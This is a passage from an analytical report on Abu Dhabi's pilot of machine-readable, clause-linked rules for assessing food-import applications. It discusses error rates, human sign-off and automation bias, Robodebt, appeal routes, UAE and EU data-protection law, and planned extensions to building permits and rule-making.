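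The wrong flags are manageable because officials have only 680 files to examine closely, instead of 10,000, and can clear those flagged by mistake. But the importer loses selling time during the review. A cheese with 50 days of shelf life left has 47 after a three-day delay.

The misses are harder to deal with because they are hidden among 9,320 passes, at a rate of one in 932. An official who looked at 40 passes a day would see one about once a month. The number of misses is also a poor measure of food safety, because a miss could be as trivial as a cheese one day short of the minimum or as serious as a health certificate for a different batch.

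Real systems rarely make both mistakes equally often. Amazon's solver-based service, for example, approved just under 2% of bad answers but only 15% of good ones. At similar rates, officials would still have to check about 8,000 of the 9,500 compliant food applications in full.

If ADAFSA rechecked a random 500 of the 9,320 passes, it would probably find no misses, because the expected number is about 0.5. It would learn more by running the system on 500 old applications that officials had correctly rejected. If the system passed ten of them, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would be about 1% to 3.6%.

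### Figures that would show whether the pilot works

ADAFSA could settle most of these questions by publishing a fairly short set of figures:

- The number of applications assessed, their share of all food-import applications, and how ADAFSA chose them. A pilot limited to importers with good records would look better than it really is.
- The median time from a complete application to an official's decision, before and after the pilot began, and the same for the slowest tenth of cases.
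- The shares that the system passes, flags, returns for missing documents and refers for judgement.
- The rates of misses and wrong flags, reported separately and measured against experts who have not seen the system's answer.
- The number of errors that came from reading documents and the number that came from the rules, clause by clause.
- How often officials reject an assessment, and whether they were overruling a pass or a failure.
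- Violations that inspectors, laboratories or shops later find in shipments that passed.

ADAFSA may already collect some of this. Fast Company Middle East's *Abu Dhabi Agriculture Authority first in sector to receive AI management ISO* reported that the authority is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The standard requires an organisation to monitor and review how it uses AI. It does not set a minimum accuracy for any system, so the certificate cannot replace the figures.

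Knowing the same error rates for officials who check applications by hand would be just as valuable. For example, a 2% miss rate would be an improvement only if officials now miss more than 2% of bad applications.

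## What officials decide and how a decision can be challenged

Abu Dhabi's main protection against a wrong assessment is the official who reviews it. Stanciuc reported that officials make the final decisions. WAM's wording in Gulf News, that officials retain "oversight and accountability for final decisions", is slightly less specific. It would still be true if software approved a shipment and an official only took responsibility for it later. WAM probably means that a person decides every case, but Abu Dhabi has not published what that person must read before signing.

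### The stated limits

CairoScene gives the most detailed description of the system's limits. It reports that people continue to judge complex cases, and that the system is "not intended to make autonomous decisions in high-stakes areas" or in cases that materially affect individual rights, eligibility or access to essential services.

These limits are hard to reconcile with the rest of the official account. If an official decides every application, high-stakes cases need no special rule. The rule may only be there for reassurance, or it could allow software to approve simple applications by itself later. The second explanation would fit CairoScene's word "decisions" better than WAM's "assessments".

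Wesam Lootah of DGE told Yovchev that TAMM processes more than 17 million transactions a year and completes 96% of them autonomously. In May, DGE's chairman, Al Kuttab (2026), had made the weaker claim, in *How AI can deliver a new era of government access and trust*, that more than 95% of service requests go through "AI-enabled channels". A clerk may still handle a request that arrives through a chatbot.

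It is also unclear what counts as high-stakes. Al Kuttab wants public institutions to remain clearly responsible wherever "rights, health, liberty or material outcomes" are involved. Lootah called health and public safety high-stakes domains in Fast Company Middle East's *Inside Abu Dhabi's race to build an AI-native government*. Contaminated poultry can make many people ill, so the food pilot is arguably high-stakes by DGE's own standard, even though most of its applications are routine.

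"Eligibility" is just as broad, because a permit decision nearly always determines whether the applicant is eligible for something. Read literally, the limits cover most of what MRG is for. On a narrower reading, they protect only individuals and so exclude most food importers, because most are companies.

The official statements also differ on who is accountable. WAM says officials are, Al Kuttab says institutions are, and Lootah told Fast Company Middle East that "human beings and institutions" both are. Suppose an encoder misread the invented clause 12, and an official then signed 200 refusals based on the error. The official can fairly be held accountable for how carefully they read each file, but the body that approved the encoded rule should be accountable for the rule.

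### Who decides that a case is routine

The promise that people will judge complex cases can be kept only if someone identifies those cases. Abu Dhabi has not disclosed who does this or what test they use.

DGE could sort by type of application, so that all renewals count as routine and all first-time imports do not. This is easy to explain to importers, but an unusual renewal would get little attention. The software could instead sort case by case, and refer an application to an official whenever a document is hard to read, two facts conflict, or a rule contains a term that is open to interpretation, such as "good reason". This would be more precise, but only for difficulties that the software can detect. If the model misclassified a chilled cheese, for example, the application would look routine.

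An official who sees every file could catch that mistake, provided they don't skip the papers because a file is labelled "routine". Giving a random selection of "routine" files a full manual check would be a sensible precaution. Importers should also be able to ask for a manual check, since they know when their product is unusual.

Residents can decline to use AutoGov, but Rashid found it unclear whether Abu Dhabi's patients can refuse AI analysis of their health records while still letting doctors use those records for treatment. The launch texts for MRG also contain nothing on whether an importer can choose a purely human review.

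### The argument for freeing officials' time

The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) argues for automation on the grounds that officials waste much of their time on checks that need no judgement. When it announced automated compliance checks in 2025, it expected them to let employees concentrate on "higher-value human interactions". Lootah calls the arrangement "co-cognition", in which AI does the high-volume routine work and civil servants apply judgement and empathy elsewhere. Al Naqbi (2026), in *We need AI to make government more human, not less*, likewise argued that AI would free employees for more complex human tasks rather than replace them.

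This is plausible for food imports. Officials who no longer have to subtract dates on hundreds of labels have more time for work that needs a food specialist, such as calling a foreign authority about an unusual certificate.

However, the remaining work is harder. An official who used to see twenty easy files and two hard ones in a day might now see ten hard ones and no easy ones. Al Hassan (2026) makes this point in *When AI lightens the workload, decisions get heavier* and argues that institutions must preserve human judgement and accountability. Al Hassan is a director general at DGE, so the department evidently knows about the problem.

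New officials also learn from easy files, because someone who has read a thousand ordinary health certificates will notice when one looks wrong. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) reports that this kind of judgement improves with experience, and that people's ability to make high-stakes decisions peaks between the ages of 55 and 65. ADAFSA's present staff gained their experience by doing the checks that MRG now takes over. Their successors will need to gain it another way, perhaps by assessing some files without seeing the system's answer.

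The time saved may also be smaller than it looks. Victoria University of Wellington's *Like drinking from a firehose* (2026) describes offices where a colleague can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. MRG's assessments are presumably much shorter, but reviewing many of them can still take hours. If 400 assessments arrive in a day and a proper review takes ten minutes, the reviews take about 67 hours, or nearly nine officials working seven and a half hours each. Two officials would have a little over two minutes for each file.

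### Whether human sign-off catches errors

Researchers have studied for decades whether people show *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The evidence is more mixed than critics of AI in government sometimes suggest.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants decided on teachers' contracts using a predicted performance score, which they believed came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Other information about the teachers contradicted the score. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert in any experiment, so the study found no automation bias of this kind.

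The second experiment did find that people were more likely to follow advice, from either source, when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected that the civil servants were more alert to discrimination because of a recent Dutch scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. In a food authority, an official who already distrusts certificates from a certain country might likewise accept a wrong flag without checking it.

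That design compared two sources of advice and did not measure how many mistakes a reviewer catches, which matters more for MRG. A 2025 trial came closer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly split 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave both the same six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received only sound recommendations, while the other received three sound ones and three into which the researchers had inserted errors. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

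All of these doctors had completed at least 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Abu Dhabi also relies on training, and according to Yovchev it has trained 95% of its civil servants in AI skills. The trial was small, and diagnosis is much more open-ended than checking a date, so we can't assume the gap would be the same size for officials. But the trial is fairly good evidence that training alone won't make people catch a model's mistakes.

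The design of the review screen can also affect whether officials catch the system's errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting was less work. People who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors. If an ADAFSA official can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to overrule the system, tired officials will tend to approve. ADAFSA could ask for a short reason for either decision.

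The most encouraging figures come from medicine. The World Economic Forum cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases, or around 640, and were right nearly nine times in ten. So experts can improve on a good system's results. But the figures leave out cases where the tool was wrong and the radiologist agreed with it, which a safeguard is meant to prevent.

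Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. As MRG's assessments improve, their errors will become rarer, and officials will find it harder to stay alert to them.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them. His deeper worry was that promising oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts blame onto front-line staff. He proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show evidence that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight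 works, and that the public should then be able to review this justification. Writing about current American policy, Spatola also argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) that a person's presence in the process matters less than whether the agency preserves the practical conditions for judgement.

Green's conclusion may be a little too pessimistic for a clause-linked check, because an official can look up a fact such as a production date. Many of the policies he reviewed covered predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, for which nobody can look up the right answer. ADAFSA could easily test whether officials do look up the facts by putting assessments with known errors into the ordinary queue, stopping those cases before they take effect, and counting how many the officials catch.

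### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-known case of a government applying a wrong rule to many people. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits.

Australia calculated these benefits for each fortnight from what a person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office had only annual income figures. The program's error was to divide the annual figure by 26 and, unless the person supplied better evidence, treat the average as their actual earnings in every fortnight.

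A hypothetical worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The worker correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. Their annual income was A$26,000, so the program counted A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, and calculated a debt. This averaging didn't create false debts for people with steady earnings all year, but people on benefits often have irregular earnings.

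Officials had used averaging before, but they usually looked for further evidence as well. Robodebt removed most of that work and left people to find payslips that were sometimes years old. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

According to the Federal Court of Australia, the government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected around A$751 million of it. It repaid the money, added A$112 million in compensation under a 2020 settlement, and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million.

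The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, and that the proposal ministers approved the next year omitted this problem. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against averaging in individual cases, in unpublished rulings. The department didn't challenge those rulings and kept using the method on everyone else. The commission recommended that wherever government automates decisions, people should have a clear path to review and a plain explanation of the process, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules in the software.

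MRG differs from Robodebt in that an official reviews each assessment and importers apply with current documents. Robodebt demanded money from people, many of them poor, for periods long past. A wrongly refused cheese shipment is a commercial loss, which is serious for a small firm but much less harmful than Robodebt's demands.

Linking a decision to its governing clause makes less difference than it seems, because each Robodebt notice could have cited a genuine provision on recovering overpayments. The mistake was in the calculation, which used a number that the law did not allow. A reviewer would have caught it only if the record had shown where the number came from, with an entry such as "fortnightly earnings A$1,000, annual total divided by 26".

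The food pilot could make the same kind of error. If a label had no production date, a program might estimate one from the expiry date and the usual shelf life of similar cheeses. The assessment would then cite clause 12(c) correctly but rely on an invented date. The program should instead return the application as incomplete.

The tribunal rulings are also relevant to how ADAFSA handles complaints. An importer who wins an appeal over the meaning of "arrival" has found an error that probably affects many other importers, most of whom will never complain, so ADAFSA should reopen their cases too. A low number of complaints in Abu Dhabi would be weak evidence that decisions are correct, because people who trust a decision are less likely to check it. Rashid cites a 2026 Edelman survey in which 86% of people in the UAE trusted the government to do the right thing, compared with 53% across 28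 other countries.

### Complaints and appeals in Abu Dhabi

The launch texts do not describe any appeal procedure specific to MRG, so an importer presumably has the same options as before.

The quickest way for an importer to challenge a decision is to correct the application. If the system misread a date, a clearer photograph of the label may be enough. An importer can also complain to ADAFSA or through the emirate's government contact centre, and ask for a more senior official to review the case. The UAE does not appear to have a general statute requiring every public body to give written reasons for its decisions, so what explanation an importer receives depends on the food rules and ADAFSA's practice.

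The next step is to go to court. Abu Dhabi runs its own courts, separate from the federal judiciary, and they can annul an administrative decision that breaks the law or misuses a power. UAE procedure has traditionally allowed 60 days from notice of the decision to bring such a case. But a cheese with 40 days of shelf life left would expire before the filing deadline, let alone a judgment. For perishable food, a review is of little practical use unless it happens within a day or two.

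Official statements support a right to challenge in principle. Al Kuttab wrote that government must be able to ask why a system made a recommendation, what data shaped it, and how someone can challenge or correct the result. The UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* reports a promise that the federal government's own use of AI in regulation will support due process and keep full human oversight. Neither statement sets a deadline or names a body to hear challenges.

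### What the data protection law covers

The United Arab Emirates' *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) appears to help people challenge automated decisions. Article 18 lets people object to decisions that result from automated processing, particularly those with legal or adverse effects. On request, the organisation must include a person in reviewing the decision. Article 13 lets people ask, free of charge, which decisions about them an organisation has made by automated processing.

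The definition of automated processing is broad enough to include systems that run "partially with limited human supervision and intervention", so an organisation could not avoid the law just by having someone click "approve". There are exceptions where the person has consented, a contract provides for the processing, or another law requires it.

None of this is likely to help anyone MRG assesses, because Article 2 exempts government bodies and their data, and that exemption would cover ADAFSA and DGE. The law also protects only natural persons, so a company that imports food has no rights under it.

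A contractor's position is less certain. The law's definition of an establishment includes companies wholly owned by the federal or a local government, and Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE's new federal data protection law* says the definition probably covers government companies. Inception42 might therefore have its own duties under the law if the pilot involved personal data. But the application files might well count as government data, which the law doesn't cover, no matter who handles it.

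The law has also been slow to take practical effect. The government was due to issue detailed regulations within six months, and organisations then have six months to comply. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in UAE* noted that the regulations were still unpublished in January 2025, and that the office responsible for enforcement did not yet exist. Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*, published after the new authority was created in June 2026, still lists the regulations as "long-awaited".

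Complaints under the law would presumably go to that authority. The authority reports directly to the cabinet, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). Its remit is wide, so it would both promote government AI and hear complaints about data use, which is a weaker arrangement than having a separate regulator.

### The SCHUFA ruling

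The European Union has faced a similar question about decisions that people make only in name. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation could try to avoid the rule by having software produce a score and a person make the formal decision.

The EU's Court of Justice limited that tactic on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency would have no duty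 to explain the score, and the bank would not be able to.

The ruling has no legal force in Abu Dhabi, but its test is useful for judging any promise that a person makes the decision. The assessment is advice if ADAFSA's officials read the papers and regularly reach their own conclusions, but under the court's reasoning it is effectively the decision if they accept nearly every assessment within seconds. The time officials spend and the number of planted errors they catch would be better evidence than a high acceptance rate alone, because officials should accept most assessments from an accurate system.

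| | UAE data protection law | EU's GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Covers government bodies | No | Yes, with exceptions such as policing |
| Covers decisions with token human review | Yes, by definition | Yes, if the decision-maker draws strongly on the automated result |
| Gives a right to human review | Yes, on request | Yes, where a contract or consent permits the automated decision |
| Protects companies that apply | No | No |

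A European food importer would therefore also get little help from data protection law and would rely on ordinary administrative law. The difference would matter much more if MRG began to cover applications from individuals.

### What a clause reference tells an applicant

MRG's greatest benefit to applicants is traceability, because a refusal can cite the clause it is based on. The importer can look up the clause, check whether it applies to the product, and decide whether an appeal is worthwhile. A lawyer can start with the disputed point. Citing clauses also makes it harder for an official to refuse an application for a reason that isn't in the rules.

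The applicant may never see which rule an assessment was based on. WAM says each assessment can be traced to a rule but doesn't specify who can trace it, and the assessment goes to an official first.

Even if ADAFSA passes it on, a clause number is only part of a reason. Suppose the importer of the late cheese shipment, which reached port on 20 November with 40 of its 90 days left, receives a notice that reads "Refused under clause 12(c)". They can tell that the problem is shelf life, but not which dates ADAFSA used. They also cannot tell whether anyone considered their letter about the storm that delayed the ship. A fuller notice might read:

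> Your cheese had 40 of its 90 days of shelf life left when the ship docked on 20 November, and clause 12(c) requires 45. We took the production date from the label and the arrival date from port records. An officer read your letter about the storm. We did not accept the storm as a good reason, because the ship left nine days late, before the storm began. Until 22 November, you can send us corrections or ask a second officer to review this decision.

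Software could fill in the first two sentences from the record of the assessment. The official has to supply the explanation about the storm, because only that part involved judgement. If a language model wrote it afterwards, the importer would get a fluent justification that might be unrelated to the official's reason for refusing.

EU law has moved towards fuller explanations of this kind. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a person is entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. By that standard, neither a clause number alone nor a printout of the encoded rule would be sufficient.

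The notice also leaves out how ADAFSA interprets its own rules. This importer lost partly because ADAFSA took "arrival" to mean the day the ship docked, and another official might once have used a different date. Importers can challenge an interpretation only if they know about it, so ADAFSA has good reason to publish its interpretations next to the clauses.

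## Planned uses in other services and in rule-making

Abu Dhabi plans to extend MRG from food imports to construction permits, business and freelance licences, access to government data, staff rules and procurement, according to CairoScene. It also plans to connect the system to TAMM. Officials could then use the encoded rules to find conflicts between departments and test a rule change before adopting it. None of these plans has a published date, and Free Press Journal noted that Abu Dhabi had not announced how many services would follow the first.

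### One pilot or 40 entities

The 40 government entities in CairoScene's report are almost certainly users of AI in general, since the Department of Government Enablement was already citing more than 40 entities in September 2025, months before the partnership with OpenAI began. MRG itself has one known pilot.

The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) also uses "use case" for almost any AI project. Its 2026 statement on Microsoft's Copilot set a target of hundreds of use cases and more than 1,000 AI agents, for work such as processing documents and answering the public. Every entity now has a chief data and AI officer, so DGE has someone to approach in each if it extends MRG.

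### Construction permits

Construction has the longest record of automated checking of any service on the list. Building codes contain many measurable rules, but software needs a suitable description of the building to apply them. An ordinary drawing consists of lines, and a program has to work out which are walls. A building information model, or BIM, is a 3D model that labels each object as a wall, door or stair and stores facts such as its width or fire rating.

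Even with a good model, some rules are much harder to check than others. In 2015 the researchers Wawan Solihin and Charles Eastman sorted building rules into four classes by what software has to do to check them. The villa rules below are invented.

| Work for the software | Example |
|---|---|
| Read a value stored in the model | A bedroom door is at least 80 cm wide |
| Calculate a value from several objects | The side wall is at least 1.5 m from the plot boundary |
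| Construct something the model lacks, then measure it | Nobody has to walk more than 20 m from a bedroom to an exit |
| Assess evidence that a design achieves a goal | An unusual layout is as safe in a fire as a standard one |

To check the walking distance, the program has to trace a route around the walls. A bedroom 12 m from the exit in a straight line might be 22 m away on foot and fail. Software can simulate smoke and crowds in the unusual layout, but an engineer still has to decide whether the simulation is realistic and the result good enough.

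Singapore has worked on this since the 1990s. Its e-PlanCheck system checked digital models against parts of the building code in the early 2000s. Programmers had to write the rules by hand, and architects had to label their models in much more detail than usual. The system never replaced review by officials.

Its successor, CORENET X, opened in December 2023. Singapore made it compulsory for large new projects from October 2025 and scheduled smaller ones to follow a year later. The design team submits one model in a national version of an open BIM format. Automated checks find missing data and test the model against some of the measurable rules. Officials from several agencies then review the same model and send a joint reply. This reduces about 20 separate approval points to three main stages. After some three decades of work, Singapore still uses automated checks to help its officials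 rather than replace them. Much of the expected saving comes from agencies working together.

Abu Dhabi's Department of Municipalities and Transport has already launched a plan review system that turns 2D drawings into 3D models and checks them for breaches of the building code, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. In June 2025 the department followed it with Binaa, a permit platform that covers new private villas first. In *Binaa Construction Permits Platform Launched*, the department promised that the platform would cut processing times by up to 70%. Binaa also checks for "over-design", such as heavy materials that a small villa doesn't need.

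By March 2026 the average time to issue a villa permit had fallen by 57%, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi approves 75 million sqm of development in 2025* (2026), and Aletihad (2026) reported a 53% fall in resubmissions. These figures are better evidence than most forecasts of "days to minutes" because they compare real permits before and after a launch. Fewer resubmissions would also be expected if architects learn about their mistakes earlier.

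It is less clear that AI caused the gains. Aletihad attributed them to the automation of complex technical reviews, but when Binaa launched, officials were still reviewing all 2D plans manually, and the department intended to introduce AI gradually. Middle East AI News' *AI to transform Abu Dhabi building permits process* reported that the platform also gives more than 15 government entities access to the same project documents. Sharing files instead of passing them between offices could account for a good part of the 57% reduction. Neither report includes the number of unsafe or unlawful designs that Binaa missed.

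MRG's role alongside Binaa is uncertain because Binaa presumably contains its own version of some building rules. If MRG encoded the same rules, each amendment would have to be made in both systems, and a design could pass one check and fail the other. Binaa could sensibly measure the building while MRG holds the rules, but two departments would then have to agree on what every measurement means.

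Dubai has planned a bolder system that will read villa drawings, check the structure, wiring and plumbing against the Dubai Building Code, and issue the permit without human review, according to Middle East AI News' *Dubai Municipality to slash building permits approval times*. The Dubai Media Office gave a 26-week schedule, including a pilot with selected engineering firms before the full rollout. Abu Dhabi could learn a lot from Dubai's error rate if Dubai publishes it. A wrong permit can be costly to reverse because a builder can't easily move a wall, even by 30 cm.

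### Licences, data access, staff rules and procurement

The other planned services also mix simple checks with questions that need judgement. The examples in this table are typical of such services and do not come from Abu Dhabi's rules.

| Service | Software can check | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Business licence | Whether the trade name is free and the premises are in a permitted zone | Which licensed activity an unusual business belongs to |
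| Freelance licence | Age, residence status and the fee | Whether a portfolio shows enough experience |
| Data access | The requester's role, the data's secrecy level and a signed agreement | Whether the purpose justifies the access |
| Staff rules | Leave balance, salary band and notice period | Whether misconduct justifies dismissal |
| Procurement | The number of quotes, the deadline and missing documents | Whether a higher-quality bid is worth its price |

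The main difficulty with business licences is classification. A "wellness studio" might offer yoga, massage or vitamin injections, and the injections could make it a clinic. If the applicant picks the wrong activity, the software may apply the rules for that activity correctly and still miss all the health rules.

Data access is probably the easiest area to encode, because computers have enforced access rules for decades. An international standard called XACML, first published in 2003, lets an organisation write policies that software uses to permit or deny requests. The policy writer must also decide how to resolve conflicts between policies, for instance by letting any denial win. It is harder to tell whether data is as harmless as its label indicates. A list of hospital visits without names may look anonymous, but someone could identify patients by combining it with a staff leave calendar.

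MRG reportedly excludes cases that materially affect individual rights. This would rule out many staff decisions, such as dismissals, but not routine checks such as whether an employee has ten days of leave left.

In procurement, a buyer can follow the rules and still defeat their purpose. If contracts above AED 500,000 required an open tender, a manager who bought AED 1.2 million of furniture in three orders of AED 400,000 would not need one. A program that checks the orders together could flag the pattern, but an auditor would have to find out whether the manager split the contract deliberately or the office expanded three times.

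MRG would also have to work with Inception's (In)Government software. Zawya reported that DGE has already ordered the software for procurement and human resources, and that DGE and Inception intend to expand it. If MRG and Inception's purchasing assistant used different versions of the purchasing rules, MRG could reject an order the assistant had placed.

### TAMM and AutoGov

TAMM offers more than 1,200 public and private services, according to CairoScene. The simplest integration would let someone apply through TAMM while MRG prepares the assessment for an official. A more useful version would run the rules before the applicant submits, so a shop owner could discover a zoning problem before signing a lease.

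AutoGov, TAMM's optional feature for automatic renewals, could benefit too. In *How government can continue serving Abu Dhabi's growing, savvy population effectively*, Al Kuttab (2025) asked why governments still expect people to remember when their driving licences expire. *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life* (Stanciuc, 2026) described TAMM as renewing IDs and paying parking fines, sometimes before the resident asks.

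For a renewal like that, a program needs little more than an expiry date, consent, a way to take payment and some assurance that the person still qualifies. Encoded rules could supply that assurance. Suppose a café's licence expires on 1 June, and a new regulation introduced since the last renewal requires cafés to hold a grease trap certificate. The program could use the encoded rules to identify the new requirement and check whether the café meets it before renewing the licence.

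1. In early May, AutoGov notices the expiry date and requests the rules that will apply on 1 June.
2. The rules engine checks the facts that the government already holds, such as the café's address and insurance.
3. It finds no grease trap certificate, so AutoGov asks the owner for that document only.
4. If everything now passes, AutoGov renews the licence. If a condition fails, an official looks at the case.

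Without the encoded rule, AutoGov might renew the licence on last year's terms, or the owner might have to complete the whole form again. Under MRG's stated limits, an official should still decide even the successful renewals, unless Abu Dhabi treats them as an AutoGov matter exempt from those limits.

Automation can also discourage people from questioning a demand for payment. A driver who gets a parking fine normally has a reason to look at it before paying. If TAMM pays it automatically, the driver may never notice that a parking sign was missing. An encoded parking rule could help, but only if TAMM shows the driver the facts behind the fine and allows time to object before taking the money.

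Abu Dhabi wants to offer the platform abroad, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to export AI-powered government services worldwide* (2026). Another government could adopt the app and perhaps the encoding method, but would need to encode its own laws.

### Finding conflicts between departments

CairoScene reported that a common format could help officials identify overlaps and conflicts between departments. In a hypothetical example, the municipality requires café tables to stand within 1.5 m of the shopfront to keep pavements open, while the fire authority bans tables within 2 m of the shopfront to keep an escape route clear. No table can comply with both rules, but the two departments might never read each other's regulations.

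```
municipal rule 4    table_distance  <=  1.5 m
fire rule 9         table_distance  >=  2.0 m
```

A logic solver searches for a distance that satisfies both rules, finds none and reports the two clause numbers. The engineer has to ask whether a café can have outdoor tables and obey both rules. If the engineer asks only whether a café can obey both, the solver will return yes, because a café with no outdoor tables breaks neither.

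The common format matters because both rules must use the same term for the same thing. If one department's code measures from the "façade" and the other's from the "frontage", the solver treats the two distances as unrelated and finds no conflict. A language model could suggest that the terms match, but a lawyer should confirm it, because the fire authority may measure from the door and the municipality from the wall.

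Two requirements can differ without conflicting. If the municipality required at least 1 m and the fire authority at least 2 m, a café could satisfy both by leaving 2 m. The government might simplify this overlap by dropping the weaker rule. Another common problem is a loop, such as when a new clinic needs a trade licence before its inspection and an inspection before its trade licence. Software can find loops by listing what each approval depends on and following the chain.

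The solver cannot determine which department should change its rule. Federal law prevails over an emirate's rule, but when two Abu Dhabi regulations conflict, the departments have to agree on an amendment or ask a higher body to choose. The method also finds conflicts only between rules that someone has encoded. MRG has had one pilot in one authority, so it cannot yet compare many rules.

### Testing a proposed change on past cases

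Officials could also test a draft rule on past applications before the rule takes effect. Suppose the municipality wants to raise the minimum gap between a villa and its plot boundary from 1.5 m to 2 m, and has measurements from 1,000 past applications. Software could apply both the current rule and the draft to each application.

| | Passes at 2 m | Fails at 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Passed at 1.5 m | 780 | 120 |
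| Failed at 1.5 m | 0 | 100 |

The new limit changes the outcome of 120 applications, which officials can then examine. If 80 of them involve very narrow plots, an exemption for such plots would reduce the number of changed outcomes to 40. No application goes from fail to pass, because a stricter limit can't have that effect. Any number other than zero would indicate an error in the code or the data.

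The new rule would probably lead to fewer than 120 refusals. Those architects left gaps of less than 2 m because the old rule allowed it, and most of them would draw a narrower house under the new one. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar point about economic policy in 1976, arguing that patterns in past data can break down when a policy changes because people adjust to it. The new rule might also lead to smaller rooms or more expensive designs, which the count does not include.

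When a government relaxes a rule, by contrast, a test on past cases may underestimate how many people the change would help. For example, owners of narrow plots may never have applied because they knew they would fail, so the old files don't include them.

Old files also lack facts that nobody needed at the time. If the draft rule allowed a smaller gap for fire-resistant walls, and the municipality had never recorded wall materials, the software couldn't apply that rule. It also couldn't predict how officials would use a new discretionary exception. Replaying old applications can't show whether a 2 m gap stops fires from spreading, which might be the whole reason for the change.

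Officials could partly remedy this by announcing the draft rule and running it beside the current one for several months without enforcing it. Some architects would start designing for the new limit, so officials would see part of the adjustment, but they would probably still underestimate it because other architects would use the old limit while it applied.

Governments have done this kind of testing with taxes for decades, usually by applying a proposed tax code to a sample of households. France's National Assembly has a public tool called LexImpact, built on OpenFisca, that estimates how an amendment would affect example households and the state budget. Governments could test permit rules in a similar way, but they would need to treat the results with the same caution.

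### The federal Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem

The UAE's federal government has a larger plan to use AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved the Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem and a new office to run it. The government plans to build a database that links federal and local laws to court rulings, government procedures and public services. AI would then track the effects of laws and suggest amendments.

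A white paper of January 2026 described a "regulatory digital twin". In engineering, a digital twin is a software model of a real object, such as a jet engine, that engineers keep up to date with measurements. A regulatory twin would model the law and how institutions apply it, so that officials could explore the consequences of an amendment before making it. It would also have to model people, who are less predictable than an engine and may respond to an amendment in unexpected ways. This is the same problem as in the villa test, but across a whole country.

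The federal government expects the system to make law-making up to 70% faster. The claim is hard to test without knowing which stages it covers. Suppose a law takes 12 months, of which research and drafting take four and consultation, review and approval take eight. Even instant research and drafting would save only a third of the time. A 70% saving would leave about three and a half months for the whole process, so the government would also have to shorten the stages in which people find objections.

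Outside experts had mixed reactions when the Financial Times reported the plan in 2025. Rony Medaglia of Copenhagen Business School thought the government seemed to want AI as a kind of co-legislator, and Vincent Straub of Oxford University warned that such models were still unreliable. The models have improved a great deal since then, but better drafting still leaves open the question of who should choose a law's aims.

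The federal database is meant to cover local laws, which would include Abu Dhabi's, so it and MRG could both end up holding machine-readable versions of the same clause. Neither WAM's launch text in Gulf News nor CairoScene's report mentions a link between the two systems. They would benefit at least from shared clause identifiers, so that whoever maintains a rule in Abu Dhabi could be alerted when a federal amendment affects it.

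The federal project mostly helps people write and revise laws, whereas MRG began by applying existing rules to applications. Each could improve the other. For example, drafters could use MRG's records to find clauses that repeatedly send food importers' files to an official, since these are good candidates for redrafting.

### Earlier work in New Zealand and Denmark

New Zealand's Better Rules project tried to combine these two tasks in 2018. For three weeks, policy advisers, legal drafters, service designers and programmers worked as a team on existing laws, including one on local property tax rebates and one on paid holidays. They mapped the concepts and decisions in each law, then wrote code from the map.

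Like Jersey's drafters, the team found that existing laws are hard to encode well and recommended developing the policy, the legal text and the code together.

Better Rules didn't make encoding a normal part of passing laws in New Zealand, but its approach spread to other governments. In 2020, for example, the Australian state of New South Wales published its rules on charity raffles and other community gaming as executable code alongside the ordinary text.

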